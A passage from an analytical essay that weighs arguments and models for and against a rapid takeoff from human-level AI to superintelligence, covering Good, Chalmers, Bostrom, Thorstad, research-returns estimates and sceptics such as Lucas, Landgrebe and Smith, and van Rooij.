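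The reply refutes the claim that all learning must be slow. It also weakens Benthall's argument, because a limit restricts a system only when the system is near it. Perfect calculation is an upper bound, but his model doesn't show that today's AI, or the first human-level AI, is close to it. Epoch AI's estimate of how fast algorithms improve suggests that engineers still had plenty of room for improvement.

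But a narrower version of the objection survives. Once a system has learned most of what existing data can teach it, further progress depends on new experiments and more hardware, and thinking faster may not speed those up much. Neither writer estimates how capable an AI would be by then. If it would already be far beyond people, the limit would come too late to prevent superintelligence. If it would be only slightly ahead, the takeoff could last decades. (The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, makes a broader complaint that the case for explosive self-improvement rests on poorly supported assumptions about growth.)

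### What the conclusion claims

In a 2016 draft written before peer review, Sotala concludes that the limits of prediction hardly restrict what AI could do, and that takeovers within "mere days or weeks" remain plausible. He reasons that, apart from trivial physical limits, he could find no minimum time that an AI would need to become superhuman.

This reason is weak. Someone who knows nothing about construction may be unable to say how long a bridge must take to build, but that gives her no reason to expect one within a week. The revised version drops the passage about days or weeks.

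Sotala concludes that there is "a reasonable chance" of AI substantially outperforming people in many domains. That falls short of superintelligence, which requires outperforming them in "virtually all" domains. He adds that progress could be very fast if an AI at roughly human level could improve mainly by running larger simulations, and more of them at once, without needing new ideas.

To turn this into a probability of a fast takeoff, a forecaster would need to fill in the following:

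P(fast) = P(enlarging is enough) × P(fast, if enlarging is enough) + P(new ideas needed) × P(fast, if new ideas needed)

The paper contains none of these numbers, and we can't derive the first one from its evidence. Nobody has enlarged a person's working memory a hundredfold, so we can't learn from studies of experts and gifted children whether that would be enough. But given those studies, it is unreasonable to assign a fast takeoff zero probability merely because the future is hard to predict.

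### Mathematics and forecasting since 2017

Theorem-proving programs could identify which steps in a proof were valid but not which were worth trying. Sotala thought reinforcement learning might supply the missing intuition, and that a program that combined the two might eventually become superhuman at mathematics.

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof combined the two in much the same way. In 2024, working with a geometry program, it reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. A year later, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI, working in ordinary language, each solved five of the six problems. That was enough for gold, though five students got full marks. In January 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao reported that AI had solved one of Paul Erdős's open problems more or less autonomously. Sotala's suggestion has held up well, although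 language models contributed more than he had anticipated.

He also expected mathematical skill to help AI improve its own software. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a system that searches for better algorithms, had sped up one important calculation in training its Gemini models by 23%. This cut total training time by only 1%, because training involves many other steps. METR's assessment of faster progress at Anthropic suggests a much larger effect, though most of its evidence is redacted. Both findings are consistent with the process Sotala described, but not with a takeoff lasting days.

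Forecasting has been harder for AI. On ForecastBench, an ongoing comparison by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.081 in October 2025 and the best language model had 0.101. (These scores use a scale half as long as the one above and are adjusted for question difficulty, so they aren't comparable with those from Tetlock's contest.) The models had already overtaken the general public, and the institute projected that they would match superforecasters around late 2026.

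The dispute with Lawrence is about whether AI can forecast much better than the best people, and matching superforecasters would show only that it can equal them. A more relevant test would be whether AI can beat chance by a wide margin on questions about political events three to five years ahead, where people mostly fail. Even if an AI answered such questions today, we would have to wait until about 2030 to score its answers.

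Language models also learned most of what they know from existing text, as Sotala's reply to Hibbard implied they would. But Sotala also hoped that AI would learn from unusually little data, and language models need far more text than any child hears. His definition of intelligence takes into account how few observations a system needs, so by that definition they are less intelligent than their test scores suggest.

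Sotala has since become doubtful that language models will lead to AGI without new breakthroughs. His 2025 post *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* describes mistakes by these models that he considers strong evidence that they won't. This doesn't contradict his paper, which is mostly about what could happen after human-level AI exists. But if he is right, we can't predict when AGI will arrive by extrapolating the progress of language models, because nobody knows when the breakthroughs will come.

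He adds that he won't change his mind at all if later models pass the same tests. This seems inconsistent, because if failing a test lowers the probability that language models will lead to AGI, passing it has to raise that probability. Suppose someone starts at 50%, thinks a failure is 60% likely, and would drop to 30% after one. To be consistent, she must go up to 80% after a pass, because 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 80% = 50%.

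Sotala explains that AI companies might read the post and fix those particular mistakes. That is a good reason to ignore later success on the published problems, since a model could solve them without reasoning any better. But it doesn't apply to new problems of the same kind that the companies have never seen. If models reliably solved those, the failures he reported would be much weaker evidence that a breakthrough is needed.

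## Arguments that human-level AI would soon lead to superintelligence

Sotala asked how far machines could surpass people at learning and prediction. An older argument starts from one thing machines could do with such abilities, which is build better machines. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, wrote that once people had a good enough machine, they could put it to work designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would then "clearly occur". Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the better-known version, which most writers date to 1965:

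1. An ultraintelligent machine would far surpass the cleverest person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones in turn, and would leave human intelligence far behind.

A machine that fits Good's definition is already a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, so Good's argument is about what would happen after the first superintelligence and can't show that human-level AI would become one. The argument also leaves out how long each new design would take. In a passage that Vinge quotes in *Technological Singularity*, Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century, but none of his argument's four steps supports a date.

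Yudkowsky later described an intelligence explosion as growth through "cognitive reinvestment", in which a system uses its intelligence to make itself more intelligent, much as a saver leaves interest in the account. Savings grow exponentially at a fixed interest rate, and they grow faster than that only if the rate rises with the balance. Most of the later debate is about whether an AI's rate of improvement would rise in this way as it became more intelligent.

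### Chalmers's premises

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, puts an intermediate level between human-level AI and superintelligence, namely AI more intelligent than the most intelligent person. He sets the bar for superintelligence at least as far above that person as that person is above a mouse. His argument runs:

1. Human-level AI will exist before long, absent defeaters.
2. If it exists, AI more intelligent than any person will exist soon after, absent defeaters.
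3. If that exists, superintelligence will exist soon after, absent defeaters.
4. So superintelligence will exist before too long, absent defeaters.

In Chalmers's argument, "before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, although he thinks "within years" would also be reasonable for the later steps. "Before too long" is the sum of all three periods. If human-level AI arrives in 2040, the argument is equally consistent with superintelligence arriving in 2041 or 2090. Chalmers's own dates were only a little narrower. In 2010 he wrote that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him, but he gave it more than an even chance before 2100.

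Hanson thought this conclusion too weak to be significant, because rising IQ scores and cultural development would eventually raise intelligence that far anyway. In his 2012 reply, Chalmers pointed out that IQ scores rise by about three points a decade, or 90 points in three centuries. That is much less than the gap between a mouse and a person, so the conclusion that superintelligence would arrive "within centuries" predicts a much larger gain than rising IQ scores would produce in that time.

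A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. Some defeaters are circumstances, such as a nuclear war or an energy shortage. Others are motivational, as when people decide not to build such machines or prevent others from building them. When Chalmers discussed this second kind with cadets and staff at West Point, they agreed that the US government would not try to prevent the machines from being built, because a foreign power might then build them first. The difficulty of the research doesn't count as a defeater, because if it did, the argument's conclusion would be only that superintelligence will come unless something stops it.

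Chalmers admits that limited resources are hard to classify. A shortage of chips could count as a defeater or as a sign that the systems never had the ability. This matters to a forecaster because, if shortages are defeaters, the argument could be sound even if the takeoff lasted a century.

He rests the first premise mainly on brain emulation and secondarily on the evolutionary argument. For the second premise he relies on what he calls extendible methods, which are ways of producing intelligence that people can easily improve. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but doing it better doesn't produce geniuses. Simulating a brain more accurately also produces the same mind. Machine learning is extendible, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer. Today's leading AI systems come from machine learning, and engineers have improved them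 in both ways, so the second premise looks stronger now than it did in 2010.

### The proportionality thesis

The third premise depends on a chain of systems, each of which designs the next. Chalmers assumes that each system is more intelligent than its designer by at least some fixed amount. To justify this, he proposes the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

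If each AI system designs a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, the 49th successor is more than 100 times as intelligent as the original system. But if the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21%, however long the chain. Both chains begin with the same 10% step, so we could not tell which one we were in from seeing one generation of AI design a better one.

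The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that a series of shrinking improvements reaches a limit. Chalmers replied that his definitions already exclude shrinking improvements by requiring each step to be at least a fixed size. This answers the formal objection but leaves open whether a designer at each level could make a step that large. Chalmers accepted that his case "may turn largely on" the proportionality thesis, and was disappointed that none of his commentators focused on it.

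His evidence for the thesis is a comparison between Alan Turing and an average person. He suggests that the difference in their design ability was relatively small, but that it enabled Turing to design a computer when the average person could design nothing important. Thorstad answers that this is a single case from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had yet to be made. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but unable to design a computer, so the example doesn't link design ability to intelligence. It is also unclear why we should call the difference small. Thorstad is right on all three points, and without the example the paper offers almost no direct support for the thesis.

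A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences offered a parody of Good's argument. A "superteacher", better than any existing teacher at every kind of teaching, would be better at training teachers. Her pupils would train still better ones, leading to a "teaching explosion". Nobody expects this, probably because a pupil's brain limits what even the best teaching can achieve. AI designers can change the system itself as well as what it learns, so the comparison doesn't refute Good's argument. But it shows that an explosion doesn't follow merely because an ability helps to produce more of itself.

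The thesis also depends on how we measure intelligence. A system that counts as twice as intelligent on one scale may count as only slightly more intelligent on a logarithmic one, and Chalmers concedes that the argument will fail on some scales. He therefore gives another version that doesn't mention intelligence. It requires one ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, and others that improve along with it. Programming ability might improve rapidly while skill in diplomacy or laboratory biology hardly improved. The argument therefore supports a forecast of superintelligence in Bostrom's sense only if nearly every ability improves along with programming.

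Even if the proportionality thesis is true, it doesn't determine how long each step would take. The 49 steps would take 49 years at one a year, or about four years at one a month. Chalmers adds that machines above human level would probably run on hardware much faster than brains, which is a reason to expect shorter steps but isn't enough to estimate their length.

### How long each doubling takes

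A simple model shows how much depends on this. Let the first doubling of an AI system's ability take one year, and let every later doubling take k times as long as the one before. The time needed for n doublings is:

1 + k + k² + … + kⁿ⁻¹ = (1 − kⁿ) ÷ (1 − k)

(When k is exactly 1, the sum is simply n years.) Ten doublings increase ability about a thousandfold.

| k | What happens | Time for ten doublings |
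|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Endless doublings within 2 years | Just under 2 years |
| 0.9 | Endless doublings within 10 years | 6.5 years |
| 1 | Steady exponential growth | 10 years |
| 1.1 | Each doubling takes a little longer | 16 years |
| 2 | Growth slows to a constant amount a year | 1,023 years |

The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff gave a version of the k = 0.5 case in 1985, and Chalmers quotes a short one that Yudkowsky wrote in 1996. The premise is that computing speed doubles every two years of work. Once AI systems do that work, each doubling of their speed halves the time they need for the next, so successive doublings take two years, one year, six months, and so on. After four years the speed would be infinite. Chalmers calls this a speed explosion and notes that it could happen without any gain in intelligence.

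*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) works out when models of an intelligence explosion produce a singularity, in the strict sense of infinite ability in a finite time. The lengths of all the generations must add up to a finite time, and the gains must add up to an infinite amount. Nothing physical becomes infinite, so the infinity only means that growth would continue until something outside the model stopped it.

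The lengths of the generations can shrink towards zero and still have an infinite sum. If the generations take one year, a half, a third, a quarter and so on, the total time is infinite, so no singularity occurs, however large the gain from each generation. If the lengths shrink only slightly faster, with the nth generation taking 1 ÷ n^1.01 years, the sum is finite. Even small and diminishing gains then lead to a singularity, but only after about 100 years.

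Predicting a singularity is different from predicting that superintelligence will arrive soon. A model can have a singularity that is a century away. If every generation takes at least a month, perhaps because training can't go any faster, the model has no singularity, but one doubling a month still produces a thousandfold gain in ten months.

### Bostrom's formula

Bostrom's model of takeoff, which Benthall's objection also used, is:

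rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is effort adjusted for quality, and recalcitrance is resistance to improvement. The formula is true by definition, so Bostrom's case for a quick takeoff consists of reasons to expect high optimization power and low recalcitrance once AI reaches human level. *Superintelligence 6*, a set of notes for the same online discussion of his book that produced the notes on surveys, summarizes his reasons. *Superintelligence 6* lists these among them:

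- Success would attract money and researchers, which would increase optimization power.
- The AI would eventually contribute more to its own improvement than people do. Bostrom calls this point the crossover, and beyond it optimization power would rise with the system's ability.
- The AI could quickly absorb everything people have written.
- Its owners could buy much more hardware.
- A single missing insight might be all that had held the system back.

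Thorstad reports the results of Bostrom's worked example. Ability doubles in 7.5 months, rises a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. These figures follow if people's effort stays constant, the AI's own effort is proportional to its ability, and the two are equal at the start. With I for ability, starting at 1, and R for recalcitrance:

change in I per month = (ln 2 ÷ 18) × (1 + I) ÷ R

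Bostrom assumes that R equals 1 ÷ I, so improvement becomes easier as the system becomes more able. The successive doublings then take 7.5, 4.7, 2.7 and 1.5 months. In terms of the simpler model, k starts at about 0.63 and falls towards 0.5. The next table changes only the assumption about recalcitrance.

| As ability rises, recalcitrance | Ability doubles in | Ability rises a thousandfold in |
|---|---|---|
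| Falls in proportion (Bostrom's example) | 7.5 months | 18 months |
| Stays constant | 10.5 months | 13 years |
| Rises in proportion | 15 months | 2,100 years |

The date of superintelligence depends almost entirely on how recalcitrance behaves, so Bostrom needs good evidence that it would fall or at least stay low. Two of his reasons now look weak. One is that a human-level AI could improve quickly by reading the internet. A discussion participant in *Superintelligence 6* wondered why an AI that could read very fast would not have read most of it before reaching human level. The other is that the AI could improve quickly by running on better hardware. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, an essay from 2018, doubts this because developers of a promising system would already be running it on nearly the best machines available. Language models support both doubts, since companies trained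 them on enormous amounts of human writing, with some of the world's largest computers, well before anyone agreed that they had reached human level.

According to the essay, Bostrom's arguments are also circular. One missing insight would produce a sudden jump only if everything else were already in place, and Bostrom doesn't show that this is likely. His point about crossover is stronger because it describes a feedback loop that could operate however AI reached human level, and it doesn't rely on unused resources.

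Even so, the loop might be weak for a long time. *Superintelligence 6* gives the example of a Google search engine that finds things 10% faster. If Google's staff spend 0.5% of their working hours searching, the improvement saves them 0.05% of their time, and the next improvement arrives hardly any sooner. AI systems that write most of a company's code feed back much more strongly, but the effect still depends on how much of the work they speed up.

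### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad gives five reasons to doubt the growth that an intelligence explosion requires. The first is that proponents bear the burden of proof and need strong evidence, because growth that keeps accelerating over many orders of magnitude is so unusual. A period of acceleration is not enough. World population grew faster and faster for much of the twentieth century, and a well-known model from 1960 implied that it would become infinite by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and forecasters now expect the population to level off at about 11 billion.

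His second reason is that good ideas become harder to find. After adjusting for inflation, a billion dollars of research produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the research effort needed to keep doubling the number of transistors on a computer chip rose 18-fold.

Bostrom supported his assumption of falling recalcitrance by supposing that Moore's law had continued with roughly constant effort. Thorstad uses the chip figures to dispute this. He is right that effort rose, but the correction is smaller than it looks. A doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 makes about 21 doublings, or a two-millionfold increase, so each doubling took only about 15% more effort than the one before. If every doubling had also doubled the research effort, each would have taken 1.15 ÷ 2, or 57%, as long as the one before.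 k would then be 0.57, compared with 0.5 if ideas had not become harder to find.

This calculation shows that progress can speed up even as ideas get harder to find, provided the supply of research grows faster than the difficulty. It doesn't show that chips could improve themselves. Unlike the number of human researchers, the number of AI researchers might double each time chips improve, since a company could run twice as many on the same hardware if each needed half as much computing power.

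Thorstad's third reason is that any step AI can't speed up will slow the whole process. If nine-tenths of the work becomes instantaneous and the rest takes as long as before, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. That would still fit a decade of research into a year, so the objection is compatible with a takeoff that most people would call quick. But the slow steps limit the acceleration unless AI also finds ways to shorten them, and some, such as building chip factories and power stations, may take years whatever the AI's abilities.

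Physical limits are the fourth reason. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, which is why many engineers expect Moore's law to end. Chalmers had already accepted that physics limits intelligence, but argued that human brains are unlikely to be anywhere near the limit. This is a good reply about how far AI could go but a weaker one about speed, because growth can slow long before it reaches a limit.

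The final reason is that intelligence may grow much more slowly than computing power. Thorstad cites research on chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, where exponential growth in computing power produced only linear improvement in performance. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold in fifty years, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

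The choice of scale is a problem for the critic's argument too. Chess ratings are logarithmic. A gain of 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against a given opponent by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds. Whether AI has improved linearly or exponentially at chess therefore depends on whether we measure ratings or odds. The relevant quantity for an intelligence explosion is how much useful AI research a system can do, which neither of them measures.

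Thorstad's objections are strongest against Bostrom's kind of example, in which ability rises a thousandfold within 18 months. They don't rule out Chalmers's weaker conclusion. Thorstad himself calculates that ability that doubled every two years would grow a thousandfold in twenty years, which is within Chalmers's "decades" even without any acceleration. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, which assesses the recent criticism from philosophers, similarly finds the most extreme takeoffs highly improbable, but considers it credible that self-improvement could, within a short time, change AI's abilities enough to matter for safety.

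### What AI research shows about k

Economists who study research use a formula that includes both the growing supply of effort and the growing difficulty of ideas. In the notation of Bloom and colleagues, which Shah and colleagues apply to AI:

growth rate of A = constant × R^λ ÷ A^β

Here A is the efficiency of AI software and R is the research effort. The number λ measures how much extra effort helps, and is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. The number β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and R rises in proportion to A, each doubling of A takes this many times as long as the last:

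k = 2^(β − λ)

Doublings get shorter if the ratio r = λ ÷ β is above 1. Davidson calls the resulting growth a software-only singularity, because it needs no new hardware.

In 2025 Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated r at about 1.2 for AI software, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They gave about a 60% chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. The range matters more than the central figure. If β is 1 and the first doubling takes a year, ten doublings take about 6 years when r is 1.2 and about 20 years when it is 0.8. They take about 14 months when r is 3.6 and about 120 years when it is 0.4.

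The proportional relation between R and A may also fail. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research in which some tasks need people, though the share of such tasks shrinks as AI improves. How much each improvement adds to research then depends on the smaller of two numbers: how fast AI's effective computing power grows, and how fast the tasks that need people stop limiting research. Suppose λ ÷ β is 1.5, the first number is 1 and the second is 0.5. Computing power alone would give 1.5 × 1 = 1.5, enough for an explosion. The need for people reduces this to 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, so growth doesn't keep accelerating.

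Computing power for experiments could hold research back in the same way. A company with a million AI researchers might still have to wait for chips to test their ideas. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines whether extra researchers can make up for scarce computing power, using data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024. One way of fitting the data implied that they largely can. Another, which accounted for the increasing size of frontier experiments, implied that more researchers or more computing power helps little without more of the other. Self-improvement would then fizzle out unless the companies also got more chips. The data aren't enough to show which result is right, and the two results lead to opposite forecasts.

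Reports from inside the companies show more directly how much AI already contributes. In September 2026 Anthropic said that its Claude models, under human supervision, led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made these ratings. The company reported no sustained doubling of its research pace, which is compatible with the 26% figure. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, research would go 1 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast.

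The doubled pace that METR found at Anthropic the following month suggests a larger effect, but we can't infer k from it, because a one-off gain followed by steady progress at the new rate would look the same as the start of an explosion. To tell them apart, someone would have to measure the pace again after AI had improved further, and separate AI's contribution from that of new staff and chips.

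Almost nobody outside the companies can currently do this, and Shah and colleagues acknowledge that good estimates of the returns to research on frontier AI are hard to obtain. Audited records of how much software efficiency improved per unit of research effort and computing power would help. It would help even more if companies gave matched teams the same chips but AI systems of different ability, since that would test the proportionality thesis on AI research itself.

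Better records might still show too late for a forecaster whether doublings are speeding up or slowing down. If the first doubling takes one year, the first two take 1.9 years if each doubling takes 0.9 times as long as the one before, and 2.1 years if each takes 1.1 times as long. Estimates of METR's doubling time already differ by far more than that, depending on which years they cover. The two cases reach the tenth doubling more than nine years apart, but a system that has doubled ten times is already about a thousand times as able as when the measurements began.

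## Arguments that superintelligence will not come, will come late or cannot be dated

People who doubt that superintelligence is coming often make forecasts too. Armstrong and Sotala count negative claims as predictions. Once we accept that perpetual motion machines are impossible, for example, we stop expecting them in the future. Their paper also quotes a Boeing engineer who said nobody would ever build a bigger plane than the 247, which held ten people.

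Saying that superintelligence will never arrive means giving it a probability of zero in every future year. Saying that it won't arrive for centuries is almost as strong a claim, because a chance of less than 1% over the next 200 years works out to less than about 1 in 20,000 a year. Davidson's lowest first-trial probability for human-level AI, 1 in 1,000, still implies about a 16% chance over those 200 years, even after 70 years of failure. Superintelligence is harder to build than human-level AI, but lowering the estimate from 16% to below 1% still takes strong evidence.

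A proof of impossibility would be enough to show that superintelligence will never come. Many sceptics don't claim to have one. Dreyfus mainly attacked the methods of his own day, and Thorstad doubts that growth in machine intelligence would be explosive. Lucas, Jobst Landgrebe with Barry Smith, and a group led by the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij do claim to have proofs.

### Lucas's argument from Gödel's theorem

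For any consistent formal system that contains arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a sentence equivalent to "this system cannot prove this sentence". If the system could prove it, the sentence would be false and the system would have proved a falsehood. The system therefore can't prove it, which means that the sentence is true. Lucas used this against AI:

1. Every machine works as a formal system.
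2. So every consistent machine has a Gödel sentence that it cannot prove.
3. A person can see that this sentence is true.
4. So no machine is equivalent to a human mind.

Armstrong and Sotala looked for the assumption that Lucas leaves unstated, which is that a program on a real computer is more like an ideal reasoner, who derives every consequence of what it accepts, than like a person. Neither people nor real computers can do that. People also hold inconsistent beliefs and can still reason, whereas in standard logic a single contradiction lets you prove anything. And nobody has written a Gödel sentence for a human being, so we don't know that people would do any better with theirs than computers do. Lucas's assumption is hard to believe of a language model, which guesses and contradicts itself much as people do.

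Even if Lucas were right that a mind and a machine can't be equivalent, that wouldn't rule out superintelligent behaviour. A machine that couldn't prove its own Gödel sentence could still be far better than people at physics, law and most of mathematics, and a superintelligence only has to exceed people in virtually all domains.

Other philosophical arguments have the same limit. John Searle's Chinese Room argument of 1980 holds that running a program is not enough for a mind. This is compatible with an AI that behaves exactly like a person, so the argument gives no reason to expect less capable machines. Bruce Edmonds argued in 2008 that no intelligence can do better than average in every possible circumstance, but Armstrong and Sotala point out that an algorithm could still outperform every human in every situation that a human will ever face.

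### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith, who is a philosopher, do mean to exclude the behaviour. Landgrebe and Smith (2019), in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, started from conversation:

1. No mathematical model can capture how people behave in dialogue.
2. So no computer program can implement such a model.
3. A machine with general intelligence would have to emulate human dialogue.
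4. So there can be no such machine.

*Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith 2026) extends the first premise to complex systems in general, including every living thing. These systems evolve, exchange energy with their surroundings and have no stable set of possible states. They are also non-ergodic, meaning that the average along one history can differ from the average across many possible histories.

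The physicist Ole Peters illustrates this with a gamble that multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or 0.6 each round, with equal probability. The average of the two factors is 1.05, so average wealth across many players grows by 5% a round. But one win and one loss together multiply a player's money by 0.9. After 100 rounds, players who began with $100 have about $13,000 on average, while the median player has about 52 cents.

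Machine learning usually assumes that a system will face the same mix of situations in use as in training. If the world changes in ways the training data don't reflect, a low error rate in training does not guarantee good performance later. Landgrebe and Smith infer from this that no system trained on data will ever have general intelligence.

This inference is much too strong. A system without a guarantee may fail in new situations, but it may also do well. People have no guarantee either, yet Landgrebe and Smith accept that human brains respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without any preparation. They are materialists, so they must accept that a physical system can do this. They hold that computers can't, because computers only run mathematical models and nobody can model such processes. But a system can act well without modelling everything it deals with, just as a chess program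 can beat a person without modelling that person's brain.

The first premise also depends on what "capture" means. Landgrebe and Smith (2023), in *Why machines do not understand*, say that machines can only partly emulate the mind, as a forecast partly emulates the weather. But weather models predict storms far better than people can without them. Partial models of the mind might likewise outperform people in virtually all domains, so the argument doesn't exclude superintelligence, even if it excludes a complete copy of a human mind.

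Some critics reply to Landgrebe and Smith that brains are physical and that a computer can in principle simulate any physical system. Landgrebe and Smith answer that this principle is only a conjecture, and that the simulation would need the starting state of about 10²⁶ particles, which nobody can measure. This answers the objection well, but engineers don't need to simulate a brain particle by particle to build a capable machine.

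Landgrebe and Smith also dispute the evidence from test scores. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test. It had audited 138 of the problems and found material flaws in 59.4% of them, as well as signs that some solutions had been in models' training data. When a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, came out in 2025, leading models solved about 23% of its problems, while similar models solved over 70% of those in SWE-bench Verified. Part of that gap exists because the newer problems are harder, and the 23% figure applies only to 2025 models. Landgrebe and Smith concede that faulty tests can't show that general intelligence is impossible.

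### Van Rooij and colleagues on intractable learning

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) argue in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* that cognition could be a form of computation and still be impossible to reproduce in practice. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data on how people behave in different situations and can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. She has to find a program, below a certain length, that chooses human-like behaviour slightly more often than chance would, and she doesn't have to succeed every time.

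To show that this is intractable, they link it to a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Each example in that problem is a string of 0s and 1s with a label that is also 0 or 1. Either some short program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than guessing, and the task is to find out which. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is NP-hard. Most computer scientists believe that the work needed to solve NP-hard problems grows so fast that large cases are out of reach. The proof then runs:

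1. Suppose Dr. Ingenia has a fast method for learning human behaviour.
2. Give it the labelled strings in place of situations and behaviours.
3. Run it several times and test the best resulting program on new strings.
4. If that program beats chance, a perfect program exists. Otherwise, almost certainly, none does.
5. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is impossible, so she has no such method.

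Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind, however impressive it seems.

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) argues that the mistake is in the second step. A method that can learn human behaviour may not work on arbitrary strings, because human behaviour is much more orderly. Human chess moves, for instance, follow the rules of chess. The proof covers only methods that could learn from any data a computer can generate efficiently. The same proof would also show that nobody can train a program to tell dark images from bright ones, or to recognize the objects in ImageNet's photographs, which researchers did in 2012.

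A repaired proof would need to define human-like behaviour precisely and allow for learning methods whose built-in assumptions happen to suit the data, as those of some neural networks suit images. Another approach might be to find a part of human behaviour that no method can learn. Messages encrypted with a secret random key are an example, but people can't predict those either, so a machine's failure to do so would hardly matter. Guerzhoy claims that van Rooij and colleagues haven't proved human-level AI infeasible, but doesn't claim to have proved it feasible.

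Guerzhoy is right about the proof. Even if it were repaired, it would rule out only one method, learning to reproduce human behaviour from examples. A superintelligence doesn't have to behave like a person. AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo, learned Go entirely by playing against itself and surpassed the versions that had studied human games.

### Multiplying many steps

It is possible to accept that machines could become superintelligent and still think an early date very unlikely. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, an entry in an essay contest run by Open Philanthropy, list ten things that must all happen. They estimate the probability of each, given that the earlier ones have happened:

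| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% |
| AI can learn faster than people | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist in large numbers | 60% |
| Chip and electricity production grow enough | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% |
| War doesn't derail progress | 70% |
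| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% |
| A severe depression doesn't derail progress | 95% |

Multiplying these probabilities gives 0.4%. A list this long can produce a low number even when every step is more likely than not. For example, ten steps at 60% each give 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6%.

One objection is that the steps are correlated. Suppose the whole problem is equally likely to be easy, with a 95% chance of success at each step, or hard, with a 25% chance at each step. Any single step then has a 60% chance of success. But the chance that all ten succeed is about 30%, fifty times the earlier figure, because each success makes it more likely that the problem is easy.

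The multiplication is still valid if each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say that theirs do, and that this lowered some of them, since they expect AGI to make war and regulation more likely. But a forecaster has to imagine a world in which several surprising things have already happened, and may not adjust the later probabilities enough. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver imagined six stages in the race for the Republican nomination and gave Donald Trump an even chance of surviving each. That gave Trump about a 2% chance of the nomination, but he won it. One such failure doesn't discredit the method, but Yudkowsky considers the mistake common enough to have a name, the multiple-stage fallacy.

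Another objection is that the list leaves out alternative routes. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reply that they kept the steps general so that none depends on a particular technology. But the second step isn't that general. An AI system that took ten years to learn surgery could still replace surgeons, because its owners could then copy it. Removing that step raises their estimate to 1%.

The 16% is also questionable because it relies on a high estimate of how much computation the brain performs. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders allow for a wide error, but their central estimate is 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second, at least 100,000 times the figure that Carlsmith thought would probably be enough.

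Their forecast is about AI that does nearly all valuable work at human cost or less and is in use on a large scale by 2043, not about the first superintelligence. They say that an expensive superhuman system wouldn't count. Removing the steps about cost, robots and production raises the probability to about 9%. This is only a rough figure for advanced AI existing somewhere, because they made the other estimates assuming that those three steps had succeeded. It also doesn't include the takeoff to superintelligence.

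### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, expect AI to transform society, but slowly, as electricity and the internet did. In slides based on the essay, Narayanan separates invention, innovation and diffusion. Language models are an invention, an AI code editor built from one is an innovation, and diffusion requires people and organizations to adopt such products and change how they work. Each stage has its own speed limits. Their newsletter of the same name adds that benefits and risks come from using AI, so even if AI improved itself, a long chain of causes would still lie between its capabilities and their social effects.

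The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the group behind *AI 2027*, disputes both the slow diffusion and the strict speed limits. The dispute about diffusion matters less than it seems, because a forecast of superintelligence is about when it first exists. Slow adoption of earlier systems would delay that date only if developers needed money, data or experience from wide use to build a superintelligence. AI companies can also use their new systems for research without waiting for anyone else to adopt them.

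Limits on the speed of invention would directly delay superintelligence. If an AI can improve only by trying things in the real world, each improvement takes as long as the trials do. Like Benthall's objection to Sotala, this argument does not establish how capable a system could become before the trials slowed its progress.

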